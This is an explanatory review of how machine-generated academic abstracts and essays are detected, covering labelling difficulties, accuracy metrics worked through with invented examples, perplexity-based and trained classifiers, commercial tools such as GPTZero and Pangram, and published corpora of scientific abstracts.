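# Detecting machine-generated abstracts and essays in academic writing: corpora, classifier results and the limits of commercial tools

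## What counts as a machine-written abstract or essay, and how is a detector's accuracy measured?

AI-text detection means judging, from a finished text alone, whether a person or a large language model (LLM) wrote it. An LLM is a program, such as ChatGPT, that writes text by predicting the next word or word fragment. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, students used it for essays and researchers for papers and abstracts. Companies such as GPTZero, Pangram and Turnitin began to sell detectors, which take a text and return a score or a verdict on whether an LLM wrote it. Older plagiarism checkers compare an essay with a database of existing texts and show the passage that the student copied. An LLM's essay is usually not copied from an existing text, so a detector has to infer its origin from the wording.

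A teacher or journal editor who must act on a detector's result often has only the text and a number, with no record of how the text was written. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". The number could be the probability that an LLM generated the essay, the probability that the student used one at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written. These can easily differ. A student who drafted an essay and then asked ChatGPT to fix the grammar certainly used AI, but ChatGPT did not generate the essay.

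### Grades of machine involvement

Fully generated text is what an LLM writes from a title, a prompt or an article, without a human draft. AI-rewritten text is a person's draft that an LLM has polished or rephrased. Mixed text has some passages written by a person and others by an LLM, as when a student writes the body of an essay and has a chatbot add the conclusion.

In a mixed document, every word has one author, so someone who knew how it was written could mark where the person's text ends and the program's begins. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) points out that rewriting removes those boundaries. Even if an LLM replaces every word of a paragraph with a synonym, the ideas are still the writer's, and neither "human" nor "machine" correctly labels any single sentence. Rewriting is also common. *EditLens* cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in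 which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the program to change the user's own text.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, separate the origin of the content from the origin of the wording, so AI-rewritten text has human content and machine wording. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) uses four classes: human text, LLM text, human text polished by an LLM, and LLM text "humanized" to pass as a person's. *MixDetect* (2026) measures AI editing by multiplying the share of the text the LLM changed by how heavily it changed that share. An essay with a fifth of its text rewritten beyond recognition can therefore score the same as one with every sentence lightly retouched, though a teacher might well judge the two differently.

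A single human-or-machine label hides all of this, and the people who assign labels disagree about where rewritten text belongs. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a corpus (labelled collection) of peer reviews, labels a review "Human" if a person wrote it and an LLM polished it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) explain in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* that GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that an AI rewrote. Anyone who tested GPTZero on those polished reviews would record errors even when the product worked as intended.

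Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much the choice of label matters. They had 99 people write in an editor that logged every edit and every exchange with an LLM, so they knew whether each word came from the person, the LLM or both. On average, about half the words in a text came from the LLM, and the text switched between human and machine passages about 23 times. Giving such a text a single label requires a cut-off, the share of AI words at which the whole text counts as machine-written. Many corpora don't state their cut-off. In two widely used ones, DetectRL and Mixset, they found documents labelled "AI" that contained no AI words, presumably because the LLM had returned the person's text unchanged. They then moved the cut-off from 10% to 50% with the same texts and detector. The detector's F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1 explained below,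 changed by at least 0.07 on every corpus and by as much as 0.8 on one.

### Where trustworthy labels come from

A finished text contains no proof of who wrote it, so researchers rely on what they know about how it was produced. For human text, the usual evidence is the date. The arXiv abstracts in *DACTYL* (2025) were all last updated on or before the day ChatGPT was released. The last update matters because an author can revise an old abstract with a new tool. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) uses papers from 2019 to 2021 that nobody revised afterwards. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) leaves a wider margin, using 34,925 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018.

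Recent writing cannot serve as the human-written sample, because too much of it has passed through an LLM. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 words that LLMs use unusually often, such as "delves", and compared their frequency with the trend before ChatGPT. They estimate that LLMs were used in 68% of biomedical abstracts from December 2025, and in 89% of papers when the main sections are counted together. If a researcher collected 100 abstracts from that month and labelled them all human, roughly 68 would contain some machine wording, and a detector that correctly flagged them would be marked as producing false positives.

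Signed statements from writers do not solve the problem. Isley and colleagues studied applications to an American master's programme that, from 2023, required applicants to attest that they had not used generative AI. GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of the 2025 applicants, compared with virtually none in the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT.

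*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of zero for Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts from 2013 to 2015, since neither tool flagged any of them. For published abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it reports "flag rates" of 14.9% for Pangram and 8.9% for GPTZero, because nobody knows which of those abstracts were written with AI help.

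Old text also has drawbacks. Huang and colleagues warn that the older papers were probably in LLMs' training data. An LLM asked to write a new passage might therefore reproduce an old one, so they deleted the 0.3% of generated passages that overlapped too closely with the originals. The results of an LLM-based detector might also depend partly on whether the LLM was trained on the human text, and they have no remedy for this. Holzwarth and colleagues note that human style may also change as people pick up the habits of LLMs or avoid the words that give LLMs away. If a detector correctly clears abstracts from 2013, that is good evidence of its accuracy on abstracts from that year, but somewhat weaker evidence of its accuracy on unaided writing from 2026.

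Another source is supervised writing. Hao (2026), of the testing organisation ETS, recommends standardized examinations in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, because candidates answer known questions while a proctor watches. Dycke and colleagues relied on their logging editor and discarded any text into which the writer had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere. That left 362 of 452 texts, enough to test a detector but too few to train one.

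Machine texts are easier to label because researchers generate them and know which LLM and instructions produced each one. They usually pair each with a human text of similar subject and length, so that a detector can't use those differences to tell them apart. Huang and colleagues gave an LLM an entire paper with one passage missing and asked it to fill the gap in the paper's style. Karr and colleagues had one LLM produce three versions of each of 642 abstracts: one polished from the abstract alone, one polished with the article at hand, and one written new from the article only. For mixed text, Chamezopoulos, Herrmannova and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the DagPap24 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers*, altered about a quarter of each of 30,000 articles and recorded the origin of every word. One of their three methods replaced words with synonyms from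 an electronic thesaurus, without any LLM, so "machine-written" there includes more than LLM output.

Text generated for a corpus is only as realistic as the prompts used to produce it, and its labels can still be wrong. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) used a corpus's raw files for its tests because two ready-made versions labelled 33% of the human text as machine-written.

### Threshold, false positive rate, detection rate and F1

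Most detectors compute a score for each text and flag the text as machine-written if its score reaches a threshold. Some base the score on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model, and others use a classifier trained on labelled examples. The invented detector in the table below has scored 100 human and 100 machine texts from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more machine-like.

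| Score | Human texts | Machine texts | Human texts scoring this high or higher | Machine texts scoring this high or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 60–89 | 9 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| 30–59 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 95 |
| 0–29 | 60 | 5 | 100 | 100 |

With the threshold at 60, the detector flags 10 of the 100 human texts, so its false positive rate is 10%. It flags 80 of the 100 machine texts, so its detection rate, or true positive rate, is 80% and its miss rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 30 raises the detection rate to 95% but also raises the false positive rate to 40%. With the threshold at 90, the false positive rate falls to 1% and the detection rate to 30%.

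The false positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector flags, and people often mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong. At a threshold of 60, the detector flags 90 texts, 10 of them (11%) wrongly. That 11% depends on the even split between human and machine texts, and it would be higher in a class where few students used an LLM.

F1 combines the share of flags that are right (precision) with the share of machine texts caught (recall, another name for the detection rate). It is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

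F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At a threshold of 60, precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and recall is 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.84. At 30 the F1 is 0.81, and at 90 it is 0.46, although precision there is 30/31. F1 gives false accusations and misses equal weight, so someone who picked the threshold with the highest F1 would choose 60 and wrongly flag one honest writer in ten.

F1 can also make a useless detector look better than it is. A program that flagged all 200 texts would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. On the full documents that Dycke and colleagues collected, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.743. The ten detectors they tested had the same median F1, with a median false positive rate of 99%.

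Macro-F1 avoids this problem by averaging the F1 scores for the machine and human classes. At a threshold of 60, the detector in the table labels 110 texts as human-written, 90 of them correctly, so its F1 for the human class is 0.86 and its macro-F1 is 0.85. The program that flags everything gets 0 for the human class and a macro-F1 of 0.33. Chamezopoulos and colleagues used macro-F1 to score their competition, where labelling every word as human-written scored 36%.

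### AUC, and why it can mislead

Unlike all the measures so far, AUC does not change with the threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The table gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one machine and one human text. A pair counts as one win if the machine text is in a higher band and half a win if both are in the same band. Each of the 30 machine texts in the top band ranks above 99 human texts and ties with one, which makes 30 × 99.5 = 2,985 wins. The next band down adds 50 × (90 + 4.5) = 4,725, the 30–59 band adds 15 × (60 + 15) = 1,125, and the lowest band adds 5 × 30 = 150. The total is 8,985 wins out of 10,000 pairs, an AUC of 0.90.

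This detector ranks a pair correctly nine times in ten, but at a 1% false positive rate it misses 70 of the 100 machine texts. Fifty of those score between 60 and 89, as do nine human texts, so a threshold low enough to catch all 50 would also flag the nine human texts. AUC barely reflects this problem because most of the correctly ranked pairs include a human text with a low score, which no sensible threshold would flag.

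A hypothetical second detector gives the human texts the same scores as the detector in the table but spreads the machine texts 70, 10, 10 and 10 from the top band to the bottom. Its AUC also rounds to 0.90, and it also catches 80 machine texts at a threshold of 60. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it catches 70, while the detector in the table catches 30. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) reports cases in which real detectors have similar AUCs but one does better at low false positive rates.

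In real tests, too, a detector can have a high AUC and still miss most of the texts it should flag. Perrone and Romano ran FastDetectGPT, a detector that needs no labelled examples, on fully generated text and measured an AUC of 0.990, with 91.2% of the texts caught at a 1% false positive rate. On human text that an LLM had rewritten, the AUC was 0.874, but the detector caught only 30.8% at the same false positive rate. GPTZero, a commercial detector with a built-in threshold, showed the same pattern when Karr and colleagues tested it on lightly rewritten versions of the 2013–2015 abstracts. Its AUC was 0.92, but at a cut-off of 0.5 on its 0-to-1 scale it flagged only 38% of the rewrites and none of the originals.

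Researchers therefore report the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, most often 1%. That rate still means ten false flags among 1,000 honest students, and Huang and colleagues go down to 0.1% and 0.01%. Setting a threshold for such low rates requires many human texts. In the table, a single text determines the 1% threshold, so one unusual essay could move it a long way. Huang and colleagues set their thresholds on about 350,000 human passages, of which about 35 are falsely flagged at the 0.01% rate. For Pangram, cost limited them to 3,000 human passages, so only three determine the 0.1% threshold, and the detection rate they report there is less certain.

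The texts used to set the threshold should also be different from those used to test the detector. Otherwise the test only shows how well the threshold fits the texts it was based on. *AEyeDE* (2026) chose its thresholds on one set of texts and kept them fixed for the test.

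## How do detectors tell machine text from human text?

Detectors rely on features that differ, on average, between human and machine text. Some measure how predictable the wording is to a language model. Others learn the differences from labelled examples, using either countable features such as word length or the raw text. Commercial products now mostly learn from raw text, though their makers publish only part of their methods.

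### Perplexity and burstiness

An LLM writes by giving every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a probability and then picking one. A detector can run the same process over a finished text and look up, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, define its logarithm as

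log PPL = −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L)

where L is the number of tokens and each p is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. The table applies this to a short sentence with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token.

| Word | Probability given the words before it | −log (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| results | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| were | 0.50 | 0.693 |
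| statistically | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| significant | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The last column adds up to 6.908. Dividing by five words gives 1.38, and raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 4. On average, the model's uncertainty at each word was equal to a choice among four equally likely words. If the sentence ended in "embarrassing", with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity would be 24. Human text contains words that a language model gives a low probability more often than machine text does, so a simple detector flags a text when its perplexity is low.

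Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe the first version of GPTZero, a rival of their own product, as combining perplexity with burstiness, which they define as the variation of perplexity across a text. Suppose one essay has four sentences with perplexities of 10, 40, 15 and 35, and another has 24, 26, 25 and 25. Both average 25, but the standard deviation is 12.7 in the first essay and 0.7 in the second, so a detector based on burstiness would classify the second as machine-written. GPTZero's website now defines burstiness more loosely, as variation in sentence length and style.

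Both numbers depend on which model supplies the probabilities. Ideally it would be the model that wrote the text, but a detector rarely knows which model did, and companies do not release full probabilities for most of their models. Hao therefore computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even for essays written by GPT-5.

### Why raw perplexity fails on formal prose

Perplexity depends on the subject and genre of a text as well as its author. Hans and colleagues call one case of this "the capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Both words are predictable given the request, but a detector is given only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" are an improbable pair. The passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text, so a simple perplexity detector would have classified it as human.

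Detectors that treat predictable text as machine-written can misjudge academic writing, because methods sections and abstracts rely on set phrases such as "These findings are consistent with", whoever writes them. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT existed. The four detectors that rely on raw token statistics flagged more than 99% of the manuscripts. Park and colleagues used each detector as supplied, so some of these errors come from thresholds suited to other kinds of text. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer of these manuscripts, but it would also miss more of the less predictable machine text.

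Perplexity also fails on text that a model has memorised. The US Constitution appears so often in training data that an LLM predicts nearly every word of it, which makes the document look machine-written.

### Comparing a text with what a model would expect

Some newer detectors test whether a text is more predictable than the same model's probabilities would imply in that context. They are called zero-shot because they need no labelled examples. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes about a hundred slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether the original is more probable than the copies. The method is slow because the scoring model has to run again over each whole copy, even when only 15% of the tokens have changed.

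Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoided the rewriting. Their reasoning is that people choose words to express a meaning, whereas an LLM leans towards words that are statistically likely. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the text through a language model once, which yields a list of probable next tokens at every position. *Glimpse* (2024) gives an example: after "President", the list might start with "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24 and "Donald" at 0.11.
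2. Draw thousands of alternative tokens from each list, always keeping the original text as the context, and compute how probable those alternatives are on average and how much they vary.
3. Subtract that average from the log-probability of the actual text and divide by the standard deviation.

The score is d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ, where x is the text and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives' log-probabilities.

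The score is the number of standard deviations by which a text's total log probability exceeds the average total for words drawn at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose a text has 16 positions, and at each one the model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and two other words 1/4 each. In base-2 logarithms, the most likely word adds −1 to the total and either of the others adds −2. Random draws would pick the most likely word about half the time, for an expected total of −24 with a standard deviation of 2. A text that uses the most likely word 8 times also totals −24, so it scores 0. A text that uses it 14 times totals −18 and scores (−18 + 24) / 2 = 3. Bao and colleagues found that human passages cluster near 0 and machine passages near 3.

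Fast-DetectGPT needs one pass through the model where DetectGPT needs about a hundred, and it cut the time for one set of tests from 22 hours to 4 minutes. It worked best when the scoring model was the one that had written the text, with an AUC of 0.989 across five open models. Bao and colleagues had to use stand-in models for ChatGPT and GPT-4 because those models' probabilities were not available, and the AUC fell to 0.934. *Glimpse* tries to close this gap by estimating the missing probabilities when a company releases only some of them.

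Binoculars, a detector by Hans and colleagues, makes a similar correction with two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity by its log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's next-token predictions are to the other. If both models gave the probabilities in the invented case above, the expected surprise would be 1.5 per word. The writer who took the most likely word 8 times averages 24/16 = 1.5, a ratio of 1, and the one who took it 14 times averages 18/16 = 1.125, a ratio of 0.75. Hans and colleagues report a mean ratio of about 1 for human text and flag anything below 0.901 as machine-generated.

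The capybara passage scored 0.73 because the predictions for such an odd text are uncertain, which made GPT-4's words unsurprising by comparison. Correcting for expected surprise also helps with formal prose, where the expected surprise is low from the start. Binoculars flagged almost none of the old manuscripts that Park and colleagues tested, although Fast-DetectGPT flagged a quarter. Binoculars can still mistake memorised text for machine text. The Constitution scored 0.76, and two more of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried also fell on the machine side of the threshold.

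Neither method needs training on each new LLM, but both rely on the scoring models resembling the one that wrote the text. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, tested them on 1,000 human abstracts and 1,000 from four recent LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.53 and Binoculars 0.40, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers attribute these scores to the older models that both detectors use for scoring. They work for GPTZero, which competes with these free tools, and they ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama-2 models instead of the Falcon pair that Hans and colleagues chose. Fast-DetectGPT did far better on the fully generated text that Perrone and Romano used, so a result for one set of generators and genres is weak evidence about another.

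### Counting features

Supervised classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. The simplest use a list of measurements of the text. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) uses 27, including average word and sentence length, the proportion of distinct words, and the rates of punctuation marks, digits, capitals and line breaks. None of the 27 records which words the text contains.

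They fed these features into a logistic regression, which multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With invented weights, a text whose words average 5.5 letters might get 4 × 5.5 = 22 points for word length, lose 1 for its digits and lose 20 for a constant that applies to every text. The sum is z = 1, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) gives a 73% probability that a machine wrote the text. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

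On ten collections of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews, this classifier reached a macro-F1 between 0.83 and 0.997. The top scores came from collections of arXiv abstracts in which the human texts had kept their original line breaks, so those scores reflect how the data was assembled more than how people write. Elsewhere the classifier found a real difference in style, because human and machine abstracts differed in average word length. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tried a vocabulary-based classifier, which weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is in the rest of the collection. It separated human from machine text almost perfectly on three sets of abstracts.

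Perplexity can serve as a feature too. Hao measured the perplexity of each sentence in an essay and recorded the average, median, minimum, maximum and percentiles. Hao then used these numbers to train a gradient boosting machine, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The classifier learns from the labelled essays how low a perplexity is suspicious, so no one has to set a threshold in advance.

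Hao values detectors based on stylistic features because anyone can inspect the features and see why an essay got its score. These detectors also tend to work better on new essay questions and unfamiliar LLMs than classifiers that take the raw text as input, because broad habits of style change less than exact wording. On familiar material, they are usually slightly less accurate than those classifiers.

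### Fine-tuned transformers

RoBERTa is a transformer, the type of neural network that LLMs use, but it is smaller than they are. It learned English by filling in words hidden in a large body of text. To make it a detector, developers add a final layer that outputs the probability that a text is machine-written. They run labelled texts through the network, compare its output with each label and adjust its internal weights slightly to reduce the error. Over many thousands of examples, the network learns which cues to use without anyone having to list them. This is called fine-tuning because it starts from a network that already handles language. Hao describes a RoBERTa detector that became highly accurate on essays from a large writing test after training on only hundreds of examples.

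Developers can't easily tell which cues a neural network uses. Adam and colleagues found a collection of scientific papers in which the human texts were all in lower case with a space before each full stop, while the machine texts had normal spelling and spacing. A network trained on these would learn to recognise capital letters. Even valid cues may work only on text from the LLMs in the training data. One widely available RoBERTa detector was trained on GPT-2 text, and it flagged 93% of the old manuscripts in the test by Park and colleagues. OpenAI released another RoBERTa-based classifier and withdrew it in 2023 because of its low accuracy.

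RADAR is a transformer detector trained together with a second program that paraphrases machine text to evade it. The detector learns from the paraphrases it missed, and the paraphraser improves in turn. This is meant to stop users from escaping detection by rewording, but it does not teach the detector what human academic prose looks like. RADAR flagged 88% of the manuscripts in the same test. When Adam and colleagues ran it on abstracts, its AUC was 0.16, which means that if one human and one machine abstract are paired at random, the human one gets the more machine-like score about five times out of six.

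### What the commercial makers disclose

Pangram's detector is a transformer classifier, and Emi and Spero describe its training in unusual detail. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including 3 million scientific papers. For each human text in the training set, an LLM wrote a "mirror", a text on the same topic and about the same length. For a student essay, they asked the LLM to suggest a title and then write an essay with that title. They also removed telltale phrases such as "Sure! Here is an essay" so the classifier would not rely on them.

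More data alone did not help for long. Accuracy stopped improving at about 400,000 randomly chosen examples, apparently because the network found most of them too easy to learn anything from. Emi and Spero therefore searched for difficult ones, a procedure called hard-negative mining ("negative" because the right answer for a human text is "not AI"):

1. Train the classifier on a starting set of 360,000 examples.
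2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect those it wrongly flags, up to 10,000 for each type of writing.
3. Have an LLM write a mirror of each wrongly flagged document.
4. Add the documents and their mirrors to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the new version is no better than the last.

The network therefore trains on the human texts that look most like machine text, alongside machine texts on the same subjects, and must learn finer differences between them. In the company's own test on about 4 million human documents kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For scientific papers, it fell from 1.54% to 0.04%.

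These figures describe texts from the same sources as the training pool, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of writing. The results for student essays are also less clear. Pangram had only 23,000 essays, too few for the mining procedure. According to the report's text, performance on the essays did not change, but the report's table shows their false positive rate falling from 0.75% to 0.04%.

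GPTZero no longer uses its original design. Adam and colleagues describe the current product as a deep-learning classifier trained on labelled text, including 1.25 million academic documents and 234,000 essays. It classifies a document as Human, AI or Mixed, and divides the AI class into pure AI text, human drafts polished by AI and AI drafts rephrased by AI. It also gives each sentence its own probability. Training penalises document-level and sentence-level errors together, but the company does not disclose their relative weight or the model's architecture.

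GPTZero's Mixed class is meant to remove the ambiguity that Schnell's instructor faced, between the probability that AI was used and the share of the text that is AI-written. GPTZero can report high confidence that a document is mixed, while the sentence scores indicate how much of it is AI text. Another feature, Deep Scan, estimates how much each sentence contributed to the AI verdict.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested versions of these products from June 2026, still describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness. GPTZero's own paper, from four months earlier, is the better authority on its design. The older description may persist because GPTZero's website lists perplexity and burstiness among the things that AI detectors in general look for. Epoch AI describes Pangram as a neural classifier that does not use perplexity, which matches Pangram's account. It describes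 Originality.ai, another commercial detector, as a classifier trained on a large labelled collection.

### Asking a chatbot, and watermarks

A chatbot asked whether it wrote a text has no record to consult and can only judge the wording. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models were not consistently better at spotting their own text than that of similar models. Models from 2026 told human from machine text with about 94% accuracy, against 52% for those from 2023 and early 2024, but correctly identifying a text as machine-written does not show which model wrote it.

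Watermarking adds evidence to the text as the LLM writes it. When words are equally suitable, such as "overcast" and "grey", a secret key helps determine which one the LLM uses, and anyone with the key can later test whether the word choices match it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's key can show that Claude was probably involved, but cannot confirm that a person wrote a text or identify another company's model. This test therefore cannot distinguish an unwatermarked LLM's text from human writing.

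## Which collections of scientific abstracts exist, and how well do classifiers trained on them do?

Abstracts are the easiest part of a scientific paper to collect. They are short and usually free to read, and a researcher can give an LLM a paper's title and ask for a new abstract. Most of the corpora published since 2022 were built this way or in a similar way, and classifiers trained on one part of a corpus usually label the rest with more than 95% accuracy. Some of that accuracy comes from flaws in the corpora, such as leftover formatting. Scores are often lower on text that an LLM only edited, and on text from LLMs that were not in the training data.

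### The earliest corpora

Liyanage, Buscaldi and Nazarenko (2022), in *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text*, made two small sets with models that predate ChatGPT. For the first, they fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on each of 100 recent arXiv papers on computational linguistics, then had it write a new paper of the same length from the original's first 50 words. For the second, they kept most of the wording of 100 abstracts on artificial intelligence, but used a model trained on arXiv text to replace the sentence that announces the paper's contribution and to write a new conclusion. They guided the model by hand to make the replacements hard to spot. The best of their eight classifiers, the small transformer DistilBERT, reached 62.5% accuracy on the generated papers and 70.2% on the partly replaced abstracts.

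These low scores are weak evidence about GPT-2's skill because the sets are so small. Liyanage and colleagues tested on 40 texts, a fifth of their 100 original and 100 generated papers. Random guessing would label at least 25 of the 40 (62.5%) correctly about one time in 13. Their word-count classifiers did much worse than guessing, with accuracies between 20% and 38%. This could happen if a paper was in the training set and its generated counterpart was in the test set, or the reverse. The two share most of their wording, so a classifier would tend to give the test text its counterpart's label, which is always wrong.

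DAGPap22, a competition held the same year with the publisher Elsevier, turned out to be too easy, with participants reaching F1 scores above 0.99. The organisers collected abstracts and excerpts that programs had summarised or paraphrased, along with text written by GPT-3 and GPT-Neo. They also labelled retracted papers as machine-generated, but Mosca, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* that this label may not always be correct. Chamezopoulos and colleagues, who ran the 2024 edition, suspect that stock phrases made the machine text easy to detect, because the summarising model often opened with "This paper is focused on".

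*Detection of Fake Generated Scientific Abstracts* (Theocharopoulos, Anagnostou and colleagues, 2023) uses a corpus of 28,662 COVID-19 abstracts. Half are human abstracts from CORD-19, a public collection of coronavirus research. GPT-3 wrote the other half from the same papers' titles, using a prompt that asked for a formal tone, academic language and a "background story of the topic". Theocharopoulos and colleagues then converted all the texts to lowercase and removed numbers, punctuation and common words such as "the". They also deleted "paper" and "study" because GPT-3 used them so often.

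This cleaning removed many superficial clues, but the classifiers still did well. The most accurate, at 98.7%, was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in order. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups, reached 98.0% using only word frequencies, so most of the difference was in vocabulary. The GPT-3 abstracts that fooled the LSTM tended to come from titles with uncommon, specific words, while title length made no difference. Theocharopoulos and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 writes more convincingly when the title contains more information.

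### Medical abstracts judged by a detector and by people

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, ran one of the first tests of ChatGPT, using the version of 15 December 2022. They took 50 recent abstracts from *Nature Medicine*, *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, and gave ChatGPT each paper's title, the journal's name and a link, which it could not open at the time. Only eight of the 50 generated abstracts used the journal's headings correctly. The invented sample sizes were more convincing. They were larger for common diseases than for rare ones, and they correlated with the real sample sizes (r = 0.76 on a logarithmic scale).

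Gao and colleagues used an existing classifier rather than training one on their abstracts. The GPT-2 Output Detector, a RoBERTa model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on text from GPT-2, gives each text a "fake" score of up to 99.98%. The median score was 99.98% for the generated abstracts and 0.02% for the originals, and the AUC was 0.94. However, a quarter of the generated abstracts scored below 13%, so the best threshold was only 1.46%. At that threshold, the detector caught 43 of the 50 generated abstracts and wrongly flagged three of the originals. Gao and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 100 abstracts, so the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The originals also came from leading journals, whereas Park and colleagues found that a similar detector flagged most of the manuscripts by non-native English speakers in their test.

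Four members of the research team each read 25 abstracts without knowing which were real. They caught 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly suspected seven of the 50 originals (14%). They described the suspected texts as vague and formulaic, and sometimes relied on details such as clinical trial registration numbers or unusual spellings. The detector's scores were no higher for the generated abstracts that the reviewers caught than for those they missed, so the reviewers and the detector were probably responding to different features. The reviewers knew that some abstracts were fake, so an ordinary journal reader would probably catch fewer.

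A larger study, *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), also found human judges unreliable. It had 242 participants, all researchers or students, and 87 of them first saw pairs of human and ChatGPT abstracts with the correct labels. Those who saw the examples were more accurate but still unreliable.

### ChatGPT corpora with thousands or millions of abstracts

CHEAT, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CHEAT*, contains 15,395 human abstracts and 35,304 made with ChatGPT. The human ones come from IEEE Xplore, a library of engineering and computing papers, where Yu and colleagues searched for 30 keywords such as "robotics" and "cloud computing". They used the model behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to make three kinds of abstract:

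- For the generated abstracts, the model received the title and keywords and a request for 200 words.
- For the polished abstracts, it received the full human abstract and an instruction to polish it.
- For the mixed abstracts, Yu and colleagues took the polished versions and put some of the original human sentences back, chosen at random.

GPABench2, by Liu and colleagues, is the largest of these corpora. It draws on 50,000 papers each from computer science, physics, and the humanities and social sciences. The computer science and physics papers all date from 2019 or earlier, before OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote an abstract from each title, completed each abstract from its first half, and polished each full abstract. It did each task with four prompts, ranging from a bare request to detailed instructions, which produced 1.8 million machine texts. With extra test texts and the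 human originals, the total is about 2.4 million, although the figure in the paper's summary is 2.8 million.

The CheckGPT classifier keeps RoBERTa's weights fixed and trains only a small network on RoBERTa's output. This means training 4 million weights, compared with 355 million for fine-tuning all of the large RoBERTa model. When CheckGPT was trained and tested on the same kind of abstract, its accuracy was above 99.2% for all three tasks, three fields and four prompts.

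Simple features that people can inspect can also help detect text that ChatGPT wrote in full. *Distinguishing academic science writing from humans or ChatGPT with over 99% accuracy* (Desaire, Chua and colleagues, 2023) used 20 hand-made features and an off-the-shelf classifier built from decision trees. The human texts were short commentary articles from the journal *Science*. The scientists wrote longer paragraphs than ChatGPT and used more words that qualify a claim, such as "but", "however" and "although". The classifier distinguished whole human articles from ChatGPT articles with more than 99% accuracy. Paragraph length is little help with abstracts, though, because most are a single paragraph.

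Liu and colleagues tested hand-made features on abstracts, using a set designed for analysing news articles, including measures of style, complexity and bias. With these features, a gradient boosting classifier reached an F1 between 0.96 and 0.98 on abstracts that ChatGPT wrote from a title. ChatGPT used longer sentences, longer words and fewer personal pronouns than the human authors.

### Whole papers and altered passages

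IDMGSP, a corpus by Mosca and colleagues, contains the abstract, introduction and conclusion of 16,000 arXiv papers and 13,000 machine-generated ones. The machine-generated papers come from SCIgen, a 2005 program that fills grammatical templates with computing jargon, and from GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and Galactica, a model that Meta trained on scientific text. SCIgen makes up its own titles, and the other generators started from the title of a real paper. ChatGPT wrote the three sections in one go, while Galactica and GPT-3 wrote them one at a time, with the earlier sections as input.

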